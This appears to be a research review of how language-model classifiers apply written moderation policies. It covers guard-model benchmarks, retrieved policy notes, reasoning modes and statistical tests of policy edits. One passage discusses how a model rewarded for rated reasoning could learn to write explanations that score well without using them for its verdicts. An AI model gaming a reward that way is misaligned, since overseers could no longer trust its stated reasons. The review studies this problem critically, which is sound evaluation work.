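Retrieved notes gave the best result and used a shorter prompt than any other set of notes. Newer models also benefited. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 74.5% with the fixed summary and 90.4% with retrieval.

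Most of this gain, however, came from choosing the right category. Without notes, Qwen3-8B already correctly flagged or allowed about 95% of items, and retrieval raised that to about 97%. For a forum that only needs to know whether to flag a post, the improvement is much smaller than the rise from 46.7% to 82.1%.

The test set also has a far higher share of violations than ordinary traffic. If the error rates were the same on the forum's 1,000 posts, 30 of which are violations, switching from the fixed summary to retrieval would catch about one more violation but wrongly flag about 18 more harmless posts. A forum with few moderators might reasonably keep the summary.

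Accuracy rose from 65.8% with one retrieved note to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with thirty. The later notes were also less relevant, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

Retrieval can also bring in a rule that almost fits. One user wrote about feeling exhausted and crying at a desk while nobody noticed. Without retrieved notes, the model correctly classed the message as ordinary sadness, but with notes about mental health risks it classed it as a more serious case. Another user asked whether growing up poor affects dating, and a retrieved rule against demeaning groups led the model to label the question as discrimination. The prompt included the instruction "Do not force an experience if it does not apply", but the model didn't follow it in either case. The paper gives these as examples and doesn't count how often such errors occur.

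The paper traces such mistakes to notes whose conditions are too broad or whose exclusions are missing. Even with a well-written policy, a search could cause the same problem by retrieving a rule without its exception. If the forum stores "Flag insults aimed at a person" and "Allow posts that quote abuse in order to report it" as separate entries, the search might retrieve only the first for a victim's post. Storing each rule with its exceptions would prevent this.

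## Does special training or step-by-step reasoning make a classifier follow its policy better?

Besides changing the prompt, an operator can choose a model trained to classify content, or let a model reason in writing before it gives a verdict. Training should help if it teaches the model to base its answer on the policy, but it can hurt if it makes the model's learned standard of harm harder to change.

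### Guard models trained on one list of harms

Llama Guard 4, which classifies text and images, was trained to detect a fixed list of hazards. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares it with Llama 4 Scout, a general model from the same family, on the random Bluesky posts. The table also includes Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept any policy, and the general Mistral model that the paper treats as Shieldstral's base.

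| Model | Policy in the prompt | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard's F1 was as low as 0.14 partly because it applied its own policy, while the researchers scored it against Bluesky's. Putting Bluesky's policy in the prompt helped. The figures fit 24 violations among 988 posts, which means Llama Guard caught 12 violations instead of 10 and wrongly flagged 62 posts instead of 104. Llama 4 Scout caught 20 violations and wrongly flagged only 46 posts.

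The researchers conclude that training on a fixed list makes a model hard to steer. But their comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of model size, because Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion.

### An adaptable guard model that flags too much

Mistral, a French AI company, made Shieldstral by merging the parameters of three models: one it had tuned on public moderation data, one it had tuned on generated data that teaches finer distinctions between policies, and a general instruction-following model. The operator asks a yes-or-no question about whether the content breaks the policy, and the model returns a score, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*.

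*Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.913 in Mistral's own test of adaptability, against 0.941 for the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On the random Bluesky posts, Shieldstral's F1 was 0.13. Much of this drop could come from how rare violations were among those posts. Shieldstral caught 23 of the 24 violations but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless posts. With the same error rates on a test where half the items are violations, its F1 would be about 0.84. Its F1 was 0.91 on the posts that Bluesky had moderated, but flagging every one of those posts would also give 0.91.

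The rest of the difference may come from how the researchers used the model. They gave it a 3,000-word policy covering many categories, while Mistral designed it to answer a question. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen training data and to moderate the inputs and outputs of language models, so ordinary social media posts may also differ from the text it was built to handle. A higher threshold would reduce the wrong flags.

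### Training on policies that disagree

In an earlier experiment, fine-tuning on a single set of labels made models more likely to keep those labels when the definitions changed. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to avoid this by training CoPE on the same texts under policies that require different verdicts. For example, a broad hate speech policy might flag a post that insults a religious group, while a narrow one that covers only violent threats would allow it. A model that applied one fixed definition of hate speech would get one of these verdicts wrong, so it has to use the policy it is given.

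The method only works if each policy is clear enough to determine the answer. The researchers produced their policies and labels in these steps:

1. They wrote a moderately strict policy for one kind of harm, with a definition, a list of violations, exceptions and borderline examples.
2. A language model reworded the policy while keeping its meaning, and an automatic labelling tool based on GPT-4 judged the same texts under both wordings.
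3. People reviewed the texts on which the two wordings gave different labels and clarified the policy. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.
4. They wrote four stricter or more lenient versions by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. For some kinds of harm, they also made three to five variants of each version with small changes, such as removing one protected group from the list.

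This produced up to about 25 policies for one kind of harm, each with its own labels for the same texts. The researchers then trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on the combinations of policy, text and label. If both wordings led the labelling tool to the same mistake, nobody reviewed it in step 3.

The table gives F1 in per cent. Ethos is a public hate speech dataset, and the other tests use the researchers' own policies.

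| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 |

CoPE's test policies were variants from the same families as its training policies, though neither the exact test policies nor the test texts appeared in its training data. On Ethos, where the policy came from elsewhere, CoPE only matched GPT-4o and scored one point higher than Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed list of harms.

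The comparison also leaves out the most informative baselines, Gemma 2 9B before training and the same model trained on policies that don't conflict. Without them, the scores show that a small model can classify well from a written policy, but not how much training on conflicting policies contributed. Scores for each policy pair would have shown more directly whether CoPE changes its verdict when the policy changes.

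### The same model before and after training

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI trained them from its general gpt-oss models and tested both. The training taught them to reason from a supplied policy to a label, but OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe the policies used in training. The table shows F1 with a single policy or short prompt, not the combined policies discussed earlier.

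| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation texts | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% |

The training raised F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points, after which the smaller model did as well as the larger one. The test policies were OpenAI's internal safety policies for the moderation texts and a short adaptation of some of them for ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot. They may therefore resemble the training policies, and neither test includes a reversed rule. DynaGuard often kept flagging content after its operators deleted the relevant rule, which is a reason to test rule reversals separately.

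### Training on policy pairs

*PolicyShiftGuard* describes a model trained directly on reversals. The researchers started with the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that reads images and text. In the first stage, they trained the model on 3,000 examples, each with an image, seven policies and the correct verdict. They shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model couldn't rely on their position.

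The second stage uses 1,908 policy pairs. One training policy, for a dating app, allows swimwear, while another, for a museum's digital archive, flags it. A photo of someone in a swimsuit can therefore appear once with each policy. Call the prompt that requires a flag q⁺ and the one that requires the model to allow the image q⁻. If s is the model's score for answering "violation", then

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

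Here m is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. If m is 1 and the model ignores the policy, the scores are equal and the loss is 1. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the first score is higher by at least 1. Both scores could still be high enough for a flag, so the researchers combined this loss with others that reward the correct answer to each prompt separately.

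PolicyShiftBench is the researchers' set of images judged under conflicting policies. One half uses policies from the first training stage, and the other half uses policies held out of training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Pair score, familiar policies | Pair score, held-out policies | Average pair score | Accuracy, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 9.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 50.7 |
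| After the first stage | 83.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| After the second stage | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 78.3 |

Special training took a 7-billion-parameter model from almost never getting a pair right to beating every general model tested, while taking 0.16 seconds per image. Most of the gain came from the first stage, which used ordinary training on varied policies. The second stage raised the average pair score by only 1.8 points, because the score rose 12.9 points on held-out policies but fell 9.3 on familiar ones. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the second stage raised the average by less than a point.

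When the researchers ran the second stage without the pair loss, the larger version's average F1 fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. With the pair loss, it rose to 76.9%. The paper concludes that pairs are essential, and they clearly were for making the second stage useful, but a forum that trained its own model could get most of the benefit from the simpler first stage. Shuffling the policies in that first stage raised the larger version's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its pair score on held-out policies by 9.7 points.

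### How new were the held-out policies?

Many of the held-out policies recombine conditions from the training policies. One held-out policy, for text in images, bans hate speech, profanity, scams, sexual advertising and web links. A training policy for a political news site bans all of these except web links. A model can therefore succeed on the held-out policy without understanding a new kind of rule.

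The bank policy that allows only identity documents is a harder test because every privacy policy in the training data flags photos of identity documents, and the training pairs never reverse that rule. The trained 7B model got 15.3% of these cases right, compared with 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. This policy explains why Gemini was more accurate overall on held-out policies. Without its 150 cases, the trained model would be about 80% accurate and Gemini about 76%.

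The same limit may apply to CoPE. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that training on a very strict and a very lenient policy prepares a model for anything in between, but a reversed rule lies outside that range. The forum should therefore be more cautious about a trained model's scores if its own policy treats something familiar in an unusual way.

The training transferred to other image tests. The 7B model's average F1 across classes rose from 48.7% to 61.7% on the five-policy test by Piao and colleagues.

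### What reasoning adds, and how long it takes

A model using step-by-step reasoning writes out intermediate steps, such as what a post contains and which rules might apply, before it gives a verdict. PolicyShiftBench tests two Qwen3.5 models with this reasoning on and off.

| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Pair score, off → on | Time per image, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.3% → 62.8% | 4.4% → 17.8% | 0.09 → 20.3 seconds |
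| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.2% → 67.2% | 18.6% → 29.8% | 0.12 → 13.1 seconds |

Reasoning improved both pair scores, but it took more than 100 times as long, and both models still scored far below the trained ones. Reasoning also made the larger model more lenient. Judging by its scores on the familiar half of the benchmark, reasoning removed about 105 wrong flags but also 50 correct ones.

The smaller model's scores call for caution because two of them conflict. On the same half, its accuracy with reasoning implies 357 errors in total, but its F1 implies 391 missed violations alone. The researchers may have left out answers in which the model never reached a verdict.

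Results for text are less favourable. *AdaGuard*, a paper from Capital One, compares several guard models on policies that the AdaGuard model was not trained on. The times are averages across all the paper's tests.

| Model | Reasoning | F1 on unseen policies | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (Gemma 4 E4B) | None | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| | Only where the model expects difficulty | 88.2% | 7.5 |
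| | For every policy | 88.2% | 11.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B | None | 79.6% | 2.3 |
| | Yes | 79.4% | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Low effort | 86.7% | 8.1 |
| | Medium effort | 86.6% | 22.1 |
| | High effort | 77.7% | 63.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised AdaGuard's score by 1.6 points but didn't improve DynaGuard's. gpt-oss-safeguard scored nine points lower with high reasoning effort than with low effort. The paper doesn't explain the drop, which could come from worse verdicts or from answers too long to finish.

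These averages combine easy and hard cases. The researchers had three models judge each combination of text and policy 32 times, and called it hard if any model gave its most common verdict less than 85% of the time. Reasoning made little difference on easy cases, but on hard ones it raised the Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points, both before training and after the first stage.

*SafePyramid* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.5. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high changed little when each rule could be applied separately, but it raised one of the benchmark's scores by 5.5 points when rules depended on each other and by 14.5 points when the whole policy framework was new. An exception is a simple case of one rule depending on another, so reasoning may help more with the forum's exception than with its ban on advertising. On this evidence, the forum could save money by using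 reasoning only on posts that a faster classifier rates as borderline.

The AdaGuard test has weaknesses. Its policies come from categories kept out of training, but they cover familiar subjects such as hate speech and harassment. The same automatic process generated both the training and test policies. A Gemma model also produced the reference verdicts, which may favour other Gemma models.

### Rewarding good reasoning about exceptions

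AdaGuard's training shows how developers can reward a model for handling exceptions properly. The researchers had another model write the training policies and told it to include conditions and exceptions. One sample policy bans coded hate speech but permits academic and journalistic analysis of it. AdaGuard learns to identify what the text contains, then what the policy covers, then whether the text complies, before giving a verdict.

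During training, whenever AdaGuard reasons about a policy in its selective mode, the researchers also sample a verdict without reasoning and compare the two.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Basic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 if the case is hard, 0.8 if easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. When reasoning has corrected a wrong verdict, the basic reward is multiplied by

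1 + 0.5 × (rating − 3) ÷ 2

Suppose the model would otherwise flag the forum post "He called me a worthless idiot. Can a moderator step in?" If its reasoning identifies the quotation and applies the exception, it might get a rating of 5 and earn 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If it allows the post because the insult is mild, the verdict is right but the reason is wrong, and with a rating of 1 it would earn only 0.75. Well-written reasoning doesn't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict, and the model gets no bonus for reasoning it didn't need.

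One instruction used to generate the training data fits exceptions poorly because it requires the verdict "violation" if a text violates any part of the policy. The forum post contains an insult aimed at a person, which the main rule bans, so a literal reading of the instruction could flag the post despite the exception. AdaGuard's published scores combine policies with and without exceptions, so they don't show whether this happened.

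Late in training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the Gemma version used it, and made a right one wrong in about 17%. These percentages are shares of all reasoned verdicts, unlike the rescue and corruption rates defined earlier. Around 40% of the verdicts differed, and the net gain was about 6 points. Some of the differences are probably random, because the two verdicts come from separate runs.

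In a separate comparison, adding the rating for sound reasoning raised F1 from about 78% to 80%. But the model also reasoned about a larger share of policies, 37% instead of 25%, so the gain may come from more reasoning rather than better reasoning.

### Does a written rationale show that the policy was applied?

Like the models' quotations from Bluesky's policy, a rationale that cites the right exception doesn't prove that the exception caused the verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning text directly. AdaGuard did reward it, and acknowledges that the rating model has biases about style and content. A model could therefore learn to write explanations that score well without relying on them more when it reaches a verdict.

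Training a model to explain its verdicts can make them worse. PolicyShiftGuard compares two versions of its 7B model trained on the same first-stage examples, one with verdicts alone and the other with a three-sentence explanation before each verdict. A language model wrote these explanations after being told the correct answer. The version trained with explanations had an average pair score of 51%, compared with 70% for the verdict-only version. The Qwen3.5 models improved with reasoning, so the problem may lie in these short, after-the-fact explanations rather than in reasoning itself.

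People also find it hard to judge which rationale fits a policy better. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about Bluesky posts, two of the researchers compared the passages each model had cited to support its verdict. Their agreement on which model had the better support was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.25).

A more reliable check is to remove the exception and rerun the model, which also works when the model writes no rationale. Li and colleagues found that guard models with written reasoning ran more than ten times slower, so they designed one that reasons without producing text. An operator can't read its reasoning steps but can still test whether changing the policy changes the verdict.

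## How can a policy writer tell whether an edit worked?

Rerunning a classifier after an edit shows which verdicts changed, but not whether they improved. The policy writer also needs posts with known correct verdicts, including many borderline cases under the edited rule. In the forum's trial on 1,000 posts, the exception for quoted abuse removed two correct flags, too few to show whether the exception lets attackers through or the verdicts changed by chance.

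### A test for a single edit

The forum can test its exception in four steps:

1. Save the old and new policies, which should differ only in the new clause. Keep the model version, the threshold and the rest of the prompt the same.
2. Collect posts just inside the exception and posts just outside it. Have moderators label them before they see the model's verdicts.
3. Run both policies on every post.
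4. For each group, count the wrong verdicts that the edit fixed and the right ones that it spoiled.

Suppose the forum collects 100 genuine reports of abuse, which the model should allow, and 100 near misses, which it should flag. One near miss is "As my uncle would say, you're a worthless idiot."

| Posts | Right before | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports | 30 | 42 | 2 | 70 |
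| Near misses | 90 | 1 | 13 | 78 |
| Both groups | 120 | 43 | 15 | 148 |

On the genuine reports, the edit fixed 42 of 70 wrong verdicts, a rescue rate of 60%, and spoiled 2 of 30 right ones, a corruption rate of 6.7%. On the near misses, it fixed 1 of 10 wrong verdicts and spoiled 13 of 90 right ones. Overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 74%, so a writer who checked only that figure would miss the damage to the near misses.

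The exact McNemar test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, checks whether the 13 spoiled verdicts could be chance. It ignores the 86 near misses whose verdicts stayed the same. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, each of the 14 changed verdicts would be as likely to be a fix as a spoil, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses can give 13 heads in 14 ways and 14 heads in one way. Doubling the total to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives

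p = 2 × (14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.002

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. For the genuine reports, where the split is 42 to 2, p is below one in a billion. The exception works, but it also affects posts it shouldn't cover. The same test gives p = 0.5 for the two correct flags lost in the earlier trial. Even if every change goes in the same direction, p can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six changes.

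The test doesn't show why the verdicts on the near misses changed. Adding plain insults, such as "You worthless idiot", would help, because a drop in flags there would mean that the edit had made the model more lenient in general. The forum should also test a reworded version of the old policy with the same meaning, since rewording alone can change verdicts. The posts also need to be independent, because a hundred near misses made by changing the names in five sentences contain little more information than the original five.

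Whether to keep the exception depends on how common each kind of post is. For every 100 posts of each kind, the edit prevents 40 wrong flags but causes 12 more missed violations, a ratio of about 3 to 1. If the forum receives ten genuine reports for every near miss, the ratio is 33 to 1. If the forum rewrites the exception to recover the 13 lost flags, it needs new near misses for the next test, because it will have fitted the wording to the old ones.

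### What happens without known answers?

People may not be able to tell whether revising a policy has improved a model's performance, although OpenAI says that its policy-reading models make it "easy for developers to iteratively revise policies to increase performance". In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write prompts for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about the coronavirus on a five-point scale. Participants revised their prompts at least four times, looking at the model's ratings between revisions. At the end, each participant rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers used those ratings to score that person's prompts.

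Four revisions didn't reliably improve accuracy, which rose for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. The average rose only from 54.2% to 55.3%. With 50 tweets, each tweet accounts for two percentage points, so some of the individual rises and falls are probably noise.

Looking at more tweets may have helped. By the end of the session, six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round had improved, compared with three of the ten who saw ten. Reading the model's explanations did not seem to help. Two of the eight people who read them improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't. These groups are too small to settle either question. People who read explanations also agreed more with each other in their own ratings, perhaps because the explanations influenced their judgement. That possibility is a good reason to label test posts before looking at the model's output.

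### Growing the test set with the policy

Few teams have a labelled test set when they start. Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* and found that they mostly judged prompt changes by looking at a few outputs. One team ran about 100 queries in an informal session and kept the prompt if the results looked good.

Lee and Kahng built a tool that adds test cases as the user edits the policy. A language model writes comments that the current policy might handle badly. When the user marks a verdict as wrong and gives a reason, the tool generates three similar comments to check whether the reason applies more widely. It then suggests a new rule and reruns the revised prompt on all the saved cases, so the user can see whether the new rule has made a previously correct verdict wrong. A language model first judges whether the new verdicts are correct, and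 the user can overrule it.

Sixteen university students tried the tool and a simpler prompt editor, spending up to ten minutes on each. They wrote moderation policies for a campus forum and for restaurant reviews. The researchers balanced which tool came first and which subject went with each tool. After each task, the students labelled 20 real comments, and the researchers compared these labels with the ones Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite produced under the student's policy.

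| Result | Simple editor | Growing test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Average number of test cases | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Average policy length | 81 words | 111 words |
| Policies with explicit exceptions or constraints | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Policies with concrete examples | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The difference in F1 is statistically significant (p = 0.024). With the simple editor, four students' final policies gave the same 20 verdicts as the default policy. Every student changed at least one verdict with the growing test set.

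The simple editor also lacked suggestions for new rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test set. The model's drafting may have improved the policies more than the extra cases did. The better policies also contained more exceptions and examples, but the study didn't test whether these caused the improvement.

The researchers narrowed this down slightly by running a simulation in which programs that applied fixed moderation rules replaced the students. A single revision raised accuracy from 40.3% to 42.8% when the tool left out the reasons and similar cases, and to 50.2% when it included them. In a longer simulation, accuracy reached 58.8% after eight rounds, so the model still got about four in ten verdicts wrong even though the rules never changed.

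### Auditing a codebook edit by edit

An error doesn't always call for an edit. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose an audit to find the cause before anyone rewrites a rule. They find the categories with the worst or most lopsided errors, then read five to ten misclassified texts for each main kind of error. The table applies their four possible causes of error to the forum.

| Cause | Example | Response |
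|---|---|---|
| Model error | The policy clearly allows a report, but the model flags it | Improve the model or how it receives the policy |
| Unclear or conflicting text | One clause allows quoted abuse and another flags every insult | Edit the policy |
| Doubtful labels | Moderators allowed one report and flagged a nearly identical one | Check the labels |
| Missing decision | Nothing in the policy settles whether users may quote old abuse | Decide on a new rule |

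Tai and Li edit the codebook only where its wording is unclear or conflicting. They then test each edit on texts they did not use to diagnose the problem, keeping the model and its settings unchanged.

In an audit of the BFRS codebook on political violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B performed worst on "other", a category defined mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. It identified only 42% of these incidents and labelled 30% as assassinations. The first edit restricted "other" to cases where the report gives too little information about the attacker and target, or where the event falls outside every other category. The second edit narrowed "assassination" so that the discovery of a body with bullet wounds counts only if the report indicates that the killer singled out the victim.

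The table shows F1 on 1,045 held-out reports before and after both edits, including a check with Gemma 4 31B.

| Category | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Other (edited) | 0.429 → 0.535 | 0.456 → 0.509 |
| Assassination (edited) | 0.746 → 0.779 | 0.685 → 0.688 |
| Riot (not edited) | 0.725 → 0.771 | 0.760 → 0.840 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 → 0.734 | 0.734 → 0.745 |

The gains for "other" and "riot" are statistically reliable for both models, while those for "assassination" are not. Tai and Li describe the improvement in "riot" as a side effect because they left its entry alone, but their new entry for "other" includes the rule that a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political.

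Llama's average rose by only 0.003, which Tai and Li take as a sign that the edits were well targeted. But it also means that other categories got worse. The three categories in the table gained a total of 0.185, while the net gain across all 12 was only 0.036 (12 × 0.003), so the other nine must have lost about 0.15 in total. Roughly half of that loss came from government attacks on civilians, where recall fell from 33% to 26%. Some of the losses may be due to chance, but a policy writer who checked only the edited categories would miss them.

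### An edit for one model may not suit another

The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European Union summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. Its guidance conflicted on statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do. Tai and Li clarified that such statements count as plain description only if they credit nobody in particular. On the held-out statements, the change raised Llama's average F1 from 0.651 to 0.679 but left Gemma's almost unchanged (0.658 to 0.654).

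Gemma made a different error, often labeling a statement as claiming credit rather than sharing it when politicians credited both their own government and the EU. The researchers wrote a clause to correct this and tested it on both models. The table shows the change in average F1.

| Model | Development sample (172 statements) | Held-out sample (321 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.024 | −0.035 |
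| Gemma | −0.030 | +0.018 |

On the held-out statements, the clause helped Gemma and hurt Llama, so Tai and Li advise testing an edit on the model that will use it. On the smaller sample, both results were reversed, so someone relying on it would have kept the clause for Llama and rejected it for Gemma. Only Llama's decline on the held-out statements is statistically reliable, so there is stronger evidence that the clause hurts Llama than that it helps Gemma.

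Tai and Li also give a rule of thumb for sample size. If an edit spoils nothing, a test needs about eight corrected verdicts to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, so the required number of texts is about 8 divided by the share that contain the error. The same arithmetic applies to spoiled verdicts. If one forum post in 500 is a disguised attack that the exception wrongly lets through, the forum would need to test about 4,000 random posts to detect the problem. Collecting near misses on purpose takes much less work.

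### Which writing tips have evidence behind them?

Willner and Chakrabarti base their six tips for writing policies on experience and informal experiments from when GPT-4 was the leading model, and they don't publish measurements. OpenAI's writing guide comes with a sample policy and a "golden set", according to OpenAI's *Download gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Hugging Face*. Developers can use a golden set to check their edits because its items have known answers. The first six tips in the table come from Willner and Chakrabarti, and the last two come from the notes in *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*.

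| Tip | Tested in the experiments described here? |
|---|---|
| Use headings, bold type and lists | Partly. Headings and bullet points did best in one study, but layout rarely mattered with a thorough codebook in another |
| Put frequent or important categories first | Partly. Changing the order changes verdicts, but no experiment tested this particular order |
| Tell the model to reason step by step | Partly. Reasoning often helped on hard cases, but more of it sometimes lowered scores |
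| Define key terms once and reuse them | Not separately |
| Split broad categories into narrow ones | Not separately |
| List what each category excludes, then what it includes | Partly. Tai and Li improved some categories by clarifying boundaries, but nobody tested putting exclusions first |
| Keep the policy to 400–600 tokens | No |
| Avoid words such as "generally" | No |

Tai and Li's edits support the advice about boundaries only indirectly. Their new entry for "other" added conditions, examples and notes about neighbouring categories all at once, so any of these could have caused the gain. To test the advice directly, the forum could keep every sentence of its policy and move the exceptions ahead of the main rule.

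Willner and Chakrabarti explain their advice on order by comparing a policy to a series of sieves, in which each category catches matching posts before they reach the next. This is why they often put allowed content first. If they are right, moving the exception for quoted abuse to the top would let through more genuine reports, but might also let through more near misses. The forum's two groups of posts would show both effects. Willner and Chakrabarti also warn that policies written this way can seem so repetitive that they are hard for people to read, a problem if human moderators use the same text.

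### When people disagree about the answer

When moderators disagree about a post, no edit can make the classifier agree with all of them. If two moderators give different verdicts on 20 of 100 posts, the classifier can match only one of them on each of those 20, so its accuracy averaged over the two moderators can't exceed 90%.

Disagreement can be much greater than that. In He and colleagues' tweet experiment, average agreement between participants (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.249. A prompt that matched one person's ratings perfectly would have scored poorly against another person's.

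Training human coders can hide gaps in a written policy. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders of the summit statements reached agreement of 0.78 on a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha). Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that the original coders relied on conventions that were never written down. A model given only the codebook would lack those conventions too.

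The BFRS labels may follow such a convention. Tai and Li list six similar reports of security forces attacking the houses or hideouts of suspected militants or outlaws. Llama labelled all six as attacks on combatants. The original coders gave that label only to the three air strikes, and labelled the other three, in which police or troops destroyed buildings on the ground, as attacks on civilians. Tai and Li treat the coders' labels as inconsistent. Six chosen examples can't establish a rule, but this pattern is a reason to ask the coders before dismissing their labels.

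Doubtful labels can also change the result of an edit test. Suppose moderators disagree about five of the 13 near misses that the model got wrong only after the exception was added. Without those five, the split is 8 to 1, and p rises from 0.002 to 0.04. Removing a sixth disputed post raises p to 0.07, and the spillover is no longer significant at the usual threshold. The forum should therefore report disputed posts separately instead of forcing a verdict on each.

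Some disagreements arise because nobody has decided what the category should cover. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith give the example of angry youths smashing shop windows, which could count as a protest under one published definition but not another. A better prompt can't determine which definition a researcher needs.

Halterman and Keith used a simulation to argue that a more accurate model won't remove the bias from an incomplete definition. In their invented data, peaceful protests slightly increased an outcome and violent events strongly reduced it. The complete codebook excluded violent events, while the incomplete one didn't mention violence. They generated 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 noisier labels to stand in for a language model's output, then applied a statistical method that uses the expert labels to correct the model's errors.

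The corrected estimates were right on average when the codebook was complete, and more accurate model labels made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates remained biased however accurate the model was, because the experts' labels had the same gap as the codebook. The simulation used no language model, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't measure how often this happens. A forum's edit test has the same weakness. If the moderators who label the test posts share a mistaken idea of what the policy should cover, an edit that makes the classifier repeat their mistake will look like an improvement.

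Halterman and Keith suggest two checks for whether a definition is complete. It should cover every feature that experts consider relevant, and two experts who apply it separately, using only the written text, should agree almost perfectly. The forum could ask two moderators to apply its policy to the 200 test posts without discussing them. If they disagree about sarcastic quotations, for example, the forum has to decide whether to allow such quotations before it can test any wording of the rule.
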